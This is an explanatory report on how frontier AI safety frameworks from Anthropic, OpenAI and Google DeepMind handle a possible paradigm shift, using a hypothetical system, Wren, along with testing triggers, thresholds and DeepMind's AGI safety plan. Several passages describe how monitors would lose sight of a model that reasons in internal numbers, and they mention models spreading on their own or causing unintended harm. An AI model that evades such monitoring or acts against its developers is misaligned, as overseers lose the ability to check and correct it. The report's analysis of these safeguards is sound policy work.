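# What frontier AI safety frameworks provide for an unexpected change in how AI is built

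## Frontier safety frameworks and the kinds of change they might meet

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds any. The risks covered most often are help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The first framework appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that studies the safety of frontier models.

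Developers wrote these documents while improving their systems mainly by training large neural networks with more computing power on more data. Google DeepMind defines this current paradigm as learning and search, scaled up with compute and data. Transformative AI may come from this paradigm or from a paradigm shift, in which another way of building the most capable systems replaces it. If the paradigm shifts, a promise to test or contain a system could turn out to rest on unstated assumptions about how the system works.

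### From threat to decision

The oldest framework is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 of which took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic started from the threats that people could misuse a model to cause mass harm and that a model could spread and act on its own against its designers' intentions. From these it derived capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic named them AI Safety Levels, after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and placed Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse over what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that make up early self-replication.

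The next part of a framework is the testing trigger, the event that obliges the developer to run its tests. Anthropic chose to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months regardless, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Effective compute adjusts that number for better algorithms, so a method twice as efficient counts as twice the compute.

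Anthropic meant the tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, with a safety margin of about sixfold effective compute. A model that falls just short of triggering them in one round can grow at most fourfold before the next, which still leaves a margin of 1.5 times. Anthropic also counted abilities that a little extra work would bring out, because anyone who stole the model could fine-tune away its refusals for less than 1% of the training cost. A model therefore belonged at level 3 if it had the dangerous ability after that much fine-tuning.

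Anthropic promised security against theft before it trained a level 3 model, and protections against misuse before it deployed one. If an alarm came before the security was ready, it would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If a model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights (its learned numbers), and the chief executive and the head of information security would meet with others to decide whether to delete them. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic summarized this as an if-then rule: if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will neither deploy it nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

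OpenAI has since followed this sequence with its model Astra. The company has two thresholds, High and Critical. Safeguards must be in place before release if a model reaches High, and already during development if it reaches Critical. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had suspected this from an earlier assessment and ran further evaluations before deciding. Meeting the threshold means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

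### Voluntary promises, mostly

Anthropic credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. It spread through the AI Seoul Summit, where sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, calls for each company to publish a framework, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and assess its models across their whole life. "In the extreme", a company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

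The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The definition does not mention neural networks, language or compute, so a system that worked on some other principle would fall under the commitments once it matched the best existing models.

These commitments are voluntary, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by the UK government in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said at the outset that regulation would have to accompany them. Some regulation now exists: California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for many of the same parts. But developers still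 choose much of what their frameworks contain, and they can withdraw the commitments they chose to make. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe how in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that a pause by one company makes little sense if its competitors carry on.

### Four kinds of unexpected change

One possibility is a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot read. Many of today's models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of bad intent. With latent reasoning, a model would do this work in its internal numbers instead of in text, and developers could monitor only its answers and actions.

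Another possible change is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after its release and the improvements last. Developers test a model before release and treat the results as valid until the next version. If the system goes on learning, those results describe an earlier state of the system than the one customers are using.

A third possibility is a method that needs far less compute. Rules based on operation counts would miss it, and many more organisations could afford to copy it. Developers might then need to protect the idea from theft more than the weights. Anthropic provided for something like this in 2023, when it promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it.

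Finally, the breakthrough may come at a company with no framework, by any method. Other developers' policies would not bind that company, however well written they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 8 July 2026) acknowledges more generally that the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers.

A fast advance by known methods is also dangerous, but it strains a framework differently. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring a gain of about eighty-one-fold. Under the 2023 rules, that faster year would require roughly twice as many rounds of testing and very likely a pause while the safeguards caught up. The framework's parts would still work, because the company could use the same measurements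 to judge how far it was from the next threshold and the same filters to screen the same sort of text.

A change of method may also make the measurements unusable. In 2023 Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's error in predicting text it had not seen. A system that does not learn by predicting text may have no such figure, or have one that is hard to compare meaningfully with older models' figures. The 2023 policy also assumed that models would climb one level at a time. Anthropic defined level 3 and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, which it compared to building an aeroplane in flight. A method that jumped past both levels in one step would produce a system before anyone had written rules for it. The procedure for overshooting would still apply, but only once the model existed.

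### Four questions and an invented system

Whether a framework would survive such a change comes down to four questions.

- Would its threshold still describe the danger?
- Would anything oblige the developer to test in time?
- Would the named safeguards still work?
- Who must revise the plan, and by when?

Wren is a hypothetical AI system whose developer has published a safety framework. It has a new architecture and was trained with a tenth of the compute used for the developer's previous best model. Wren reasons in internal numbers rather than text, and after its release in March it keeps learning from the work its customers give it. It cannot help a novice make a known pathogen in March, but by June it can.

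In version 2 of its framework, as METR quotes it, OpenAI sets the High threshold for biology at meaningful help that enables a novice to create known biological or chemical threats. This threshold still works for Wren, which meets it in June, because it doesn't depend on a model's architecture. Other thresholds depend partly on causes. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial reason. If human researchers doubled the speed of progress by inventing Wren, the second condition would not seem to apply.

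The testing rules work less well. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, so a rule like OpenAI's would require testing Wren before March, and Wren would correctly pass. OpenAI also covers incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, but somebody must first notice the gain. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind looks for such gains with automated benchmarks, which it may run when a training run ends, but Wren's training never ends. A fixed schedule would work better. Anthropic's three-month rule of 2023 would require another test in June, and Microsoft's rule of a check at least every six months would require one in September, three months after the danger began. A trigger based only on training compute might never fire.

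Some safeguards would still work. Wren's customers still type requests and read answers, so a filter can still check those texts, and a locked-down network confines one kind of software about as well as another. Monitoring is harder. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. With Wren, they would have only the actions. OpenAI measures this reliability during training and before deployment, so it would probably notice the loss. That would help, but it would not supply a replacement. Whatever expert attackers established about Wren's defences in March applies to the system as it was then and may not hold now.

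The remaining option is to revise the framework. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, whereas only nine have capability thresholds. But a revision clause can be very loose. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches may evolve and promised to explain any changes publicly, but they set no deadline. Anthropic's version 3.4 is more exact, in that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The clause sets no date by which anyone must propose a change and names no event that would force one. In practice, a revision may come only after the event that prompts it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on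 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra had neared the critical level in cybersecurity.

### Neutral thresholds and neutral responses

A provision is method-neutral if it applies to any system with the stated ability, however that system was built. Wren passes easily on the threshold but poorly on monitoring, and a single document can show the same split if its threshold is method-neutral but the response attached to it is not. The developer would then recognise the danger but find that the measures it had promised were designed for a different kind of system.

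The main table in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework combines technology-neutral terms with terms tied to present technology. One column describes thresholds, such as AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. A neighbouring column gives the company's own plans, which refer to current methods. They include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers (models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers), and assessments of Claude's behaviour that draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings. Anthropic says the specifics of its weapons safeguards may change so long as the protection stays as strong. The aim of those safeguards is therefore technology-neutral, but someone would still have to invent the new methods for achieving it.

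A developer can write a response that applies however a model is built, and Anthropic has done so in a third column of recommendations for the whole industry. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its models. This is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The recommendation would apply to Wren as well as to Claude, but it is harder to hold a developer to. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

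## Compute-based testing triggers and the arrival of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. At the time Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks that tied some of their testing to growth in effective compute. By the end of February 2026 all three had dropped that rule. The episode is only a partial test of how frameworks work when progress starts to come from a new source, because reasoning models still belong to the current paradigm.

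### How reasoning models gain ability

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. For years, pretraining took nearly all of the training compute, and a bigger pretraining run was the main way to get a better model. The fine-tuning that followed was shorter and taught the model to follow instructions.

To make a reasoning model, developers add a long stage of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and training adjusts the weights to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at splitting a problem into steps, checking its own work and abandoning approaches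 that fail.

Reasoning models gain further ability from the computation they do while answering. Each word a model writes takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that writes 10,000 words of reasoning uses about a hundred times as much as one that writes 100. On hard problems, the longer attempt often succeeds where the shorter one fails. This extra computation doesn't count as training compute because it doesn't change the model's weights.

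A model can therefore improve a good deal without a matching increase in pretraining. In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months before it. OpenAI does not publish the figures, but if the estimate is right, a developer that tested only when raw training compute rose would not have tested GPT-5.

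### The triggers as first written

None of the three companies relied on raw compute, or on effective compute alone. Anthropic added its three-month rule in 2023 because it expected models to improve between big training runs. It also thought higher risk levels might call for testing at every doubling, or for a larger safety buffer to allow for fast progress after pretraining.

OpenAI (2023) set a tighter compute trigger in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023. It promised to run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, before, during and after training. That included whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". This was the only one of the three triggers that explicitly covered new methods. OpenAI did not define a breakthrough, so someone at the company would have had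 to judge whether a new method counted as one.

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

In 2024 Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that pace, a model line would have met a twofold trigger about five times a year, a fourfold trigger two or three times, and a sixfold trigger about twice. In an average year, Anthropic's three-month rule would therefore have required more rounds of testing than its compute rule.

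### Calculating effective compute

Anthropic defined effective compute most fully in version 2.0 of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. Under that definition, effective compute has risen by a factor of K if the new model performs as well as the baseline model would have if trained with K times the compute.

Suppose a baseline model used 10²⁵ FLOP in training and solves 40% of a set of coding and science problems. The trend among smaller models of the same design suggests that 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would raise the score to 50%. A new model with a better algorithm reaches 50% with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It used twice the baseline's training compute but has four times its effective compute, so Anthropic's rule requires the company to test it thoroughly.

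The 35-fold estimate multiplies gains in the same way. Anthropic assumed that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency improves 2.8-fold, and improvements made after pretraining add a threefold gain, for a product of about 35. It cited published research for the first two figures. The third was its own informal estimate, and reasoning training falls mostly under that figure.

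The calculation depends on a trend line for the old design, so it can fail when a new method is introduced. If the old design levels off at 65% however much compute goes into it, and the hypothetical Wren scores 70%, then no value of K describes the gain, because the old design would never reach Wren's score.

A new method may also help much more with some tasks than with others. A reasoning model might, for example, write code as well as the old design would with twenty times the compute, but recall facts no better than before. A geometric average that weights the two skills equally puts K at about 4.5, which is enough to require testing. If coding carries only a quarter of the weight, K is about 2.1, which is not enough. The duty to test would then depend on weights that somebody may have chosen before the method existed. Anthropic planned to use this kind of weighted mix of datasets, but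 it called the whole matter an open research question and said it might switch to another metric.

Timing was also a problem, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, and a reasoning model gains much of its advantage afterwards. The company treated six months of accumulated improvements made after pretraining as a reason to test, because it had no metric that could estimate their effect more precisely. A model that met neither the compute condition nor the six-month condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer decided otherwise.

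A rule about pausing had the same weakness. If Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than it could yet provide, it promised not to train another of equal or greater capability, which it defined as having at least as much effective compute as the first. It would check this by monitoring the new model during pretraining. A developer could follow that procedure with a smaller model that stayed below the limit throughout pretraining, then push it past the limit with reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not discuss this case, which arises because the check takes place before much of the model's improvement.

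### Why Anthropic gave up the sixfold buffer

Version 2.0 kept the testing trigger at a fourfold increase in compute but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It also removed the sixfold safety buffer between the warning threshold and the dangerous level of capability.

Anthropic lengthened the interval because it had found that testing every three months pushed teams to run evaluations often instead of making them more thorough. The company disclosed on its updates page that its latest round of testing had finished three days late, and that the extra days had produced better tests.

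Anthropic removed the buffer for two reasons. It had found that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced", and it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. The second problem had already arisen in one area of risk, where the evaluations had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold margin and staff had instead relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the danger was small for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that exact predictions might become necessary later.

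That smoothness matters a great deal. Suppose a model is just short of the alarm under the 2023 scheme, and a new kind of training improves it tenfold on the relevant tasks all at once. The model would then be at about 1.7 times the danger point. Unless the company had also been measuring during that stage of training, the next test would come too late to give a warning.

Anthropic also stopped relying on a fixed list of tests. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. They had to allow for the prompting, fine-tuning and software tools that a realistic attacker could use, and make informal forecasts of how much the results would improve with further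 training and better techniques.

These requirements suit an unfamiliar method better, because a developer can argue that a system is far from a threshold without assuming how the system works. But they are harder to enforce. Anthropic could report that it had missed the sixfold buffer because the buffer was a number, whereas an informal forecast gives no number to check against.

The update came about a month after o1-preview, but Anthropic did not cite reasoning models as a reason for it. Anthropic did acknowledge that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before answering, and best-of-N sampling, which takes the best of several attempts. Like reasoning models, both techniques improve performance by using more computation to produce an answer. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially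 underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

### How the compute triggers ended

| Company | Compute trigger | Time trigger | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold (September 2023) | Three months | Interval became six months in October 2024; compute trigger ended with the February 2026 rewrite |
| OpenAI | More than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (December 2023) | None fixed | Absent from version 2, April 2025 |
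| Google DeepMind | Sixfold (May 2024) | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Absent from version 2.0, February 2025 |

Google DeepMind was the first to drop its compute trigger. Version 2.0 of its framework replaced both figures with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. The change came five months after the release of o1-preview, but the timing is not evidence that o1-preview caused it.

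OpenAI came closest to naming reasoning models as a cause. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), the company explained that it could release better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning brought new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It concluded that it needed automated evaluations that could keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check that those evaluations were sound. It also urged the industry to adapt its safety work to what it called the reasoning paradigm.

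OpenAI attributed its faster releases, and the automated testing they required, to reasoning models, but it did not give that reason for dropping the twofold rule. The twelve key changes in its change log do not include the removal of that rule or of its words about a major algorithmic breakthrough, which were the part best suited to a paradigm shift. OpenAI now ties testing mainly to releases and significant gains in capability, so it may well test a system built by a new method, but the invention of the method is no longer listed as a separate reason to test.

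Anthropic kept its compute trigger longest. The changes it listed for versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025, concerned thresholds, safeguards and the scope of its security standard. It dropped the trigger on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite. By version 3.4, the company reported on risk every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. In that version, Anthropic justifies the new approach mainly by citing competition between developers. It adds that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That argument applies to fixed tests in general, and Anthropic does not single out reasoning models.

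### The thresholds held up better

The capability thresholds still worked when reasoning models arrived. As METR recounts, OpenAI found that o1-preview and o1-mini reached its medium level of biological risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. OpenAI later judged that versions of its deep research agent without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help. The company's levels described what a person could do with a model's help, so they applied whether that help came from a larger pretraining run or from longer reasoning.

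OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their thresholds in this period, mostly because they had changed their minds about the risks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework. Anthropic decided that early signs that a model could replicate itself did not call for level 3 safeguards after all, and turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further study. Anthropic's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons kept almost the same wording from October 2024 to July 2026.

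One threshold did depend on effective compute. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would consider AI to have dramatically accelerated AI research if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, as much in one year as it had on average in two. Since the average annual increase was 35-fold, the threshold was 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold increase. A company that could not calculate effective compute for a new method could not have applied this test either. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. It now uses effective compute only to illustrate the idea.

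OpenAI made a similar change. In 2023 its example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that found and confirmed a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. In 2025 one of its signs of critical self-improvement was a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The newer measure uses reasoning models as its example and depends less on compute, but people have to judge what counts as a generation.

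The loss of the compute triggers matters most before release. A rule that requires a test at every fourfold increase in compute applies during training, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Under version 2, OpenAI tests a model at a checkpoint during development if the company's forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk by then. Forecasters can draw on years of earlier results for a familiar kind of model, but they have none for the first model of a new kind and may have little reason to expect trouble.

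Reasoning models were an easy case in this respect. OpenAI released them as new products, so its usual pre-release testing covered them. Like earlier models, they took questions and gave answers in text, so evaluators could keep many of their existing tests and allow the model more time to think. Their written reasoning also gave developers something new to monitor, which Wren would not provide.

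## Google DeepMind's research plan and its assumption that the current paradigm continues

Google DeepMind's research plan assumes that the next big advances in AI will grow out of the current paradigm, as reasoning models did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dragan, Shah and colleagues announced the plan on 2 April 2025 in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*.

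The plan is a research agenda, so it sets few conditions for releasing any particular model. It concentrates on misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The plan is based on five assumptions, the first of which is that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way to increase AI capability for the foreseeable future.

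### What counts as the current paradigm

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm by three ideas. Developers get better systems by scaling up computation and data. Systems turn those resources into abilities through learning, in which they adjust themselves to data or feedback, and search, in which they try many options and keep the best. Algorithmic innovations make learning and search more efficient. The definition also includes the tools and software that developers build around a model.

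In a July 2025 podcast episode, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, co-author Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the assumptions, explained to Daniel Filan how loose this definition is. The assumption would still hold if developers dropped the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or switched to evolutionary search, which makes random changes to many candidate systems and keeps the ones that do best. Albanie's examples of what would break it were a computer copy of a human brain and something like the old expert systems, which followed rules written by people, and he found it hard to think of others.

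The safeguards are meant for a narrower set of systems, namely foundation models (large general-purpose models) whose abilities come from gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program measures how wrong the model's output is and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Evolutionary search does not work this way, so a system produced by it would fall within the assumption but outside the plan's scope.

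| System | Within the current paradigm? | Within the plan's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| New network design, trained by gradient descent | Yes | Yes, though some safeguards may not fit it |
| Network found by evolutionary search | Yes, according to Albanie | No |
| Hand-written expert system | No | No |
| Computer copy of a human brain | No | No |

The hypothetical Wren would belong in the first row if its developer had trained it by gradient descent. It learns from data, and its low training cost is the kind of algorithmic innovation the definition includes. But the plan sets aside the risk that a system's goals drift as it learns in use, and Wren produces no written reasoning for anyone to monitor. Parts of the plan would therefore stop working even if no one at the company concluded that the paradigm had shifted.

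Filan raised a similar case, an agent that reasons strictly by probability and improves with more computation, which he thought might not break the assumption. Albanie answered that it would still require "pretty heavy revisiting" of some components, because the team's ideas about oversight assume the usual way of training a model. Filan pointed out that some oversight research began with agents of this kind, and Albanie accepted that some of it might carry over. Even if a system fits the definition, the safeguards may not work on it, so each one has to be checked.

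### Why the authors assume it

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for planning around the current paradigm. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with measures a developer could put in place at short notice. That favours safeguards that fit how companies train models now. They also argue that planning to reduce a risk requires at least a basic model of how AI will be built.

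If future systems learn from feedback, people must be able to tell them which actions are good. Once a system is more capable than its overseers, they can no longer do this unaided. Google DeepMind therefore proposes amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers.

That feedback covers only the situations that come up in training, so the next step is robust training, which looks for situations where the system behaves badly and adds them to the training. The feedback also takes a lot of resources, so after release a monitor that needs fewer would check everything the system does and pass on only the most suspicious cases for full review. All these steps assume a system that learns from feedback, or at least AI that can help judge the system, and nobody can design good feedback for a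 system that might not learn from it.

The argument is much weaker for measures outside the model. Google DeepMind also recommends treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions, logs of what it does and a sealed-off environment. These precautions depend far less on how the system works, so a company could prepare them for an unfamiliar system without knowing its design.

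### Three claims about continued progress

Google DeepMind defends the assumption with six claims. Three of them answer the objection that the current paradigm will stop producing progress. The first is that more compute, more data and better algorithms have driven long-run progress. Google DeepMind cites one estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and another that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language performance has halved about every eight months.

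Google DeepMind next argues that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at such rates until 2030. It relies on a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a signal needs to pass through a large network. The analysis concluded that none of these would prevent a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. If both trends held for five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold and efficiency about 180-fold, so the assumption that the current paradigm continues still allows effective compute to increase roughly 185,000-fold.

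The third claim is that scaling will keep producing meaningful gains. The authors would be surprised if it didn't, but they are less confident in this claim than in the first.

These claims have mostly held up. Albanie told Filan that when he was writing the section in late 2024, the largest reported training runs were already well above the trend Epoch had first projected. Capabilities have also kept advancing. Seventeen months after the plan appeared, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

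By Epoch's estimate, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which makes the size of the largest training run a poorer guide to capability. Google DeepMind's plan had partly allowed for this, because its definition of the current paradigm includes computation used in answering.

### Three claims about rivals

The other three claims answer the objection that a new paradigm will displace the current one. Google DeepMind argues that the current paradigm has a large head start in money and expertise. The cost of training a frontier system rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and companies have built data centres that a different method might not use as efficiently. Workers have also trained for the current paradigm. In 2023, the online school Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in AI courses.

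They also expect that, as long as the current paradigm delivers progress, investors will have less reason to fund alternatives, which are riskier, take longer and could leave companies unable to use what they have already built. Finally, they know of no alternative, mature or early-stage, that comes close to matching the current paradigm.

These claims are weaker than the first three. A head start in money and staff gives the current paradigm an advantage over methods that need a lot of both, but a method that needed little of either could still succeed. A new method that ran well on the same chips would also share part of the advantage.

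Google DeepMind acknowledges a counterargument to this assumption, which is that rising costs make a cheaper method more attractive. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years. Google DeepMind still expects the vast majority of research money to stay with the current paradigm, but it gives no figures for spending on alternatives.

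The claim that the current paradigm has no serious rival is the hardest to check, because Google DeepMind can only report the rivals it knows about. The company concedes that the claim is not decisive and that the history of science contains many paradigm shifts. Developers also explore unusual designs. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team has studied DiffusionGemma, a language model that refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing one word after another. But that model also learns from data, so it fits the company's definition of the current paradigm.

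Filan suggested making a rough estimate of the chance of a shift with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has not happened yet. If the current paradigm has lasted twelve years, the rule gives a 1 in 14 chance that it ends in the next year (Filan rounded this to about one in twelve) and a 28% chance that it ends within five years. If the paradigm is only seven years old, the five-year chance rises to 38%. The rule uses no information about AI except the paradigm's age, so these figures are too rough to rely on. They do suggest that a company planning five years ahead should take the possibility of a shift seriously.

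### What happens if the assumption is wrong

Shah and colleagues expect very different consequences depending on which of the two objections proves right. If progress under the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the plan will fail "relatively gracefully", because AI that has stopped improving poses less of the danger the plan is meant to prevent.

That may be too comforting, since the two objections are linked. Google DeepMind argues that continued progress discourages investment in alternatives. If progress stopped, companies with expensive data centres and thousands of researchers would have a strong reason to look for another approach. A stall could therefore make a paradigm shift more likely, and the graceful failure might last only until somebody found a new method.

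Google DeepMind's research plan acknowledges that if a new paradigm takes over, many of the company's plans will "no longer be appropriate" and it will have to "fundamentally reconsider" its approach. This admission is unusually frank, but the plan names no warning sign that would start the reconsideration, no deadline for finishing it and no person or committee responsible for it. The plan also doesn't specify what the company would do with a new kind of system in the meantime, such as whether it would keep the system inside the company until the new plan is ready.

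Dragan and colleagues describe an AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, which analyses risks and recommends safety measures. The council is an obvious candidate to decide whether the paradigm has shifted, but they do not give it that task.

The company may well revise its plan before any shift happens. The evidence for the assumption covers only the years to 2030, and Albanie told Filan that the team was highly likely to replan within that time. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, the transcript of a 2026 podcast interview by Rob Wiblin, Shah said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, though he said he was speaking only for himself. Regular replanning would help with a shift that took years, but much less with one that took months.

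### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind also assumes what it calls "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capability will rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort rise. Under this assumption, the company has time to test its methods on each generation of systems and correct mistakes before the next. It can also put off work on some distant risks, because it expects warning before they arise.

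The plan does not assume that capability will rise smoothly over calendar time. AI systems may come to do much of the research themselves, in which case years' worth of research effort could fit into weeks. Albanie told Filan that, at that speed, the team could keep estimating how much further growth in research effort its safeguards could handle, and prepare the next set before reaching that limit. Filan asked what would happen if the team reached the limit every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie answered that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work, and that progress would have to stop if the team couldn't become confident enough in the next step. He was describing his own understanding of the plan, whose promise to reconsider does not include such a stop.

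Shah and colleagues' assumption of continuity allows for sudden, unpredictable improvements, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model that suddenly became good at one part of a cyberattack would still be held back by the parts it did badly.

Google DeepMind draws its evidence from history and test results. Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve, partly because progress is the sum of many small advances and partly because the remaining problems limit overall performance. In one AI study, researchers could predict a model's overall scores from models trained with a tenth of the compute, with an error of up to 20 percentage points. In another, researchers used models trained with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error rate across 17 tasks to within one point. Google DeepMind also searched for single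 tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to scoring above 90%, and found only a few. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, with more than ten times the training compute of the model before it.

An error of 20 points is large when deciding whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind also cautions that some apparent jumps disappear if researchers choose a different measure, but researchers may not know which measure to choose until after the jump. It adds that somebody outside the company could discover a technique that greatly improves models already on sale, which would suddenly give the public abilities nobody had tested for safety.

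Nearly all this evidence comes from familiar methods. The paper acknowledges that the historical argument may not hold after a large enough paradigm shift, and refers back to its promise to reconsider. It also says that, even within the current paradigm, a sudden improvement from a radically different training technique is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. The assumptions that the paradigm will continue and that progress will be gradual could therefore fail together, because a paradigm shift might end the gradual progress that the company relies on to warn it of such a shift.

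### The case for a sudden breakthrough

The greatest threat to the plan is that a small team could find a much better method that needs little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) considers this scenario far more plausible than most safety researchers do. In its classic version, a system goes from unimpressive to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. According to Shapira's summary in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes thinks that language models will level off before they become truly dangerous and that the real threat is a later, brain-like kind of AI.

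Byrnes regards the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout and starting from random settings. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a rather small genome, and that design has changed little since the ancestors we share with chimpanzees. Yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not found yet. He guesses that a human-level system of this kind could be trained from scratch on something like a single consumer graphics card.

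He also expects the last steps to go quickly. Neuroscientists have published a vast number of papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks engineers could use them once somebody understood the main idea. A finished system would learn new jobs by itself, much as people do, without a company having to collect data and build a training programme for each one.

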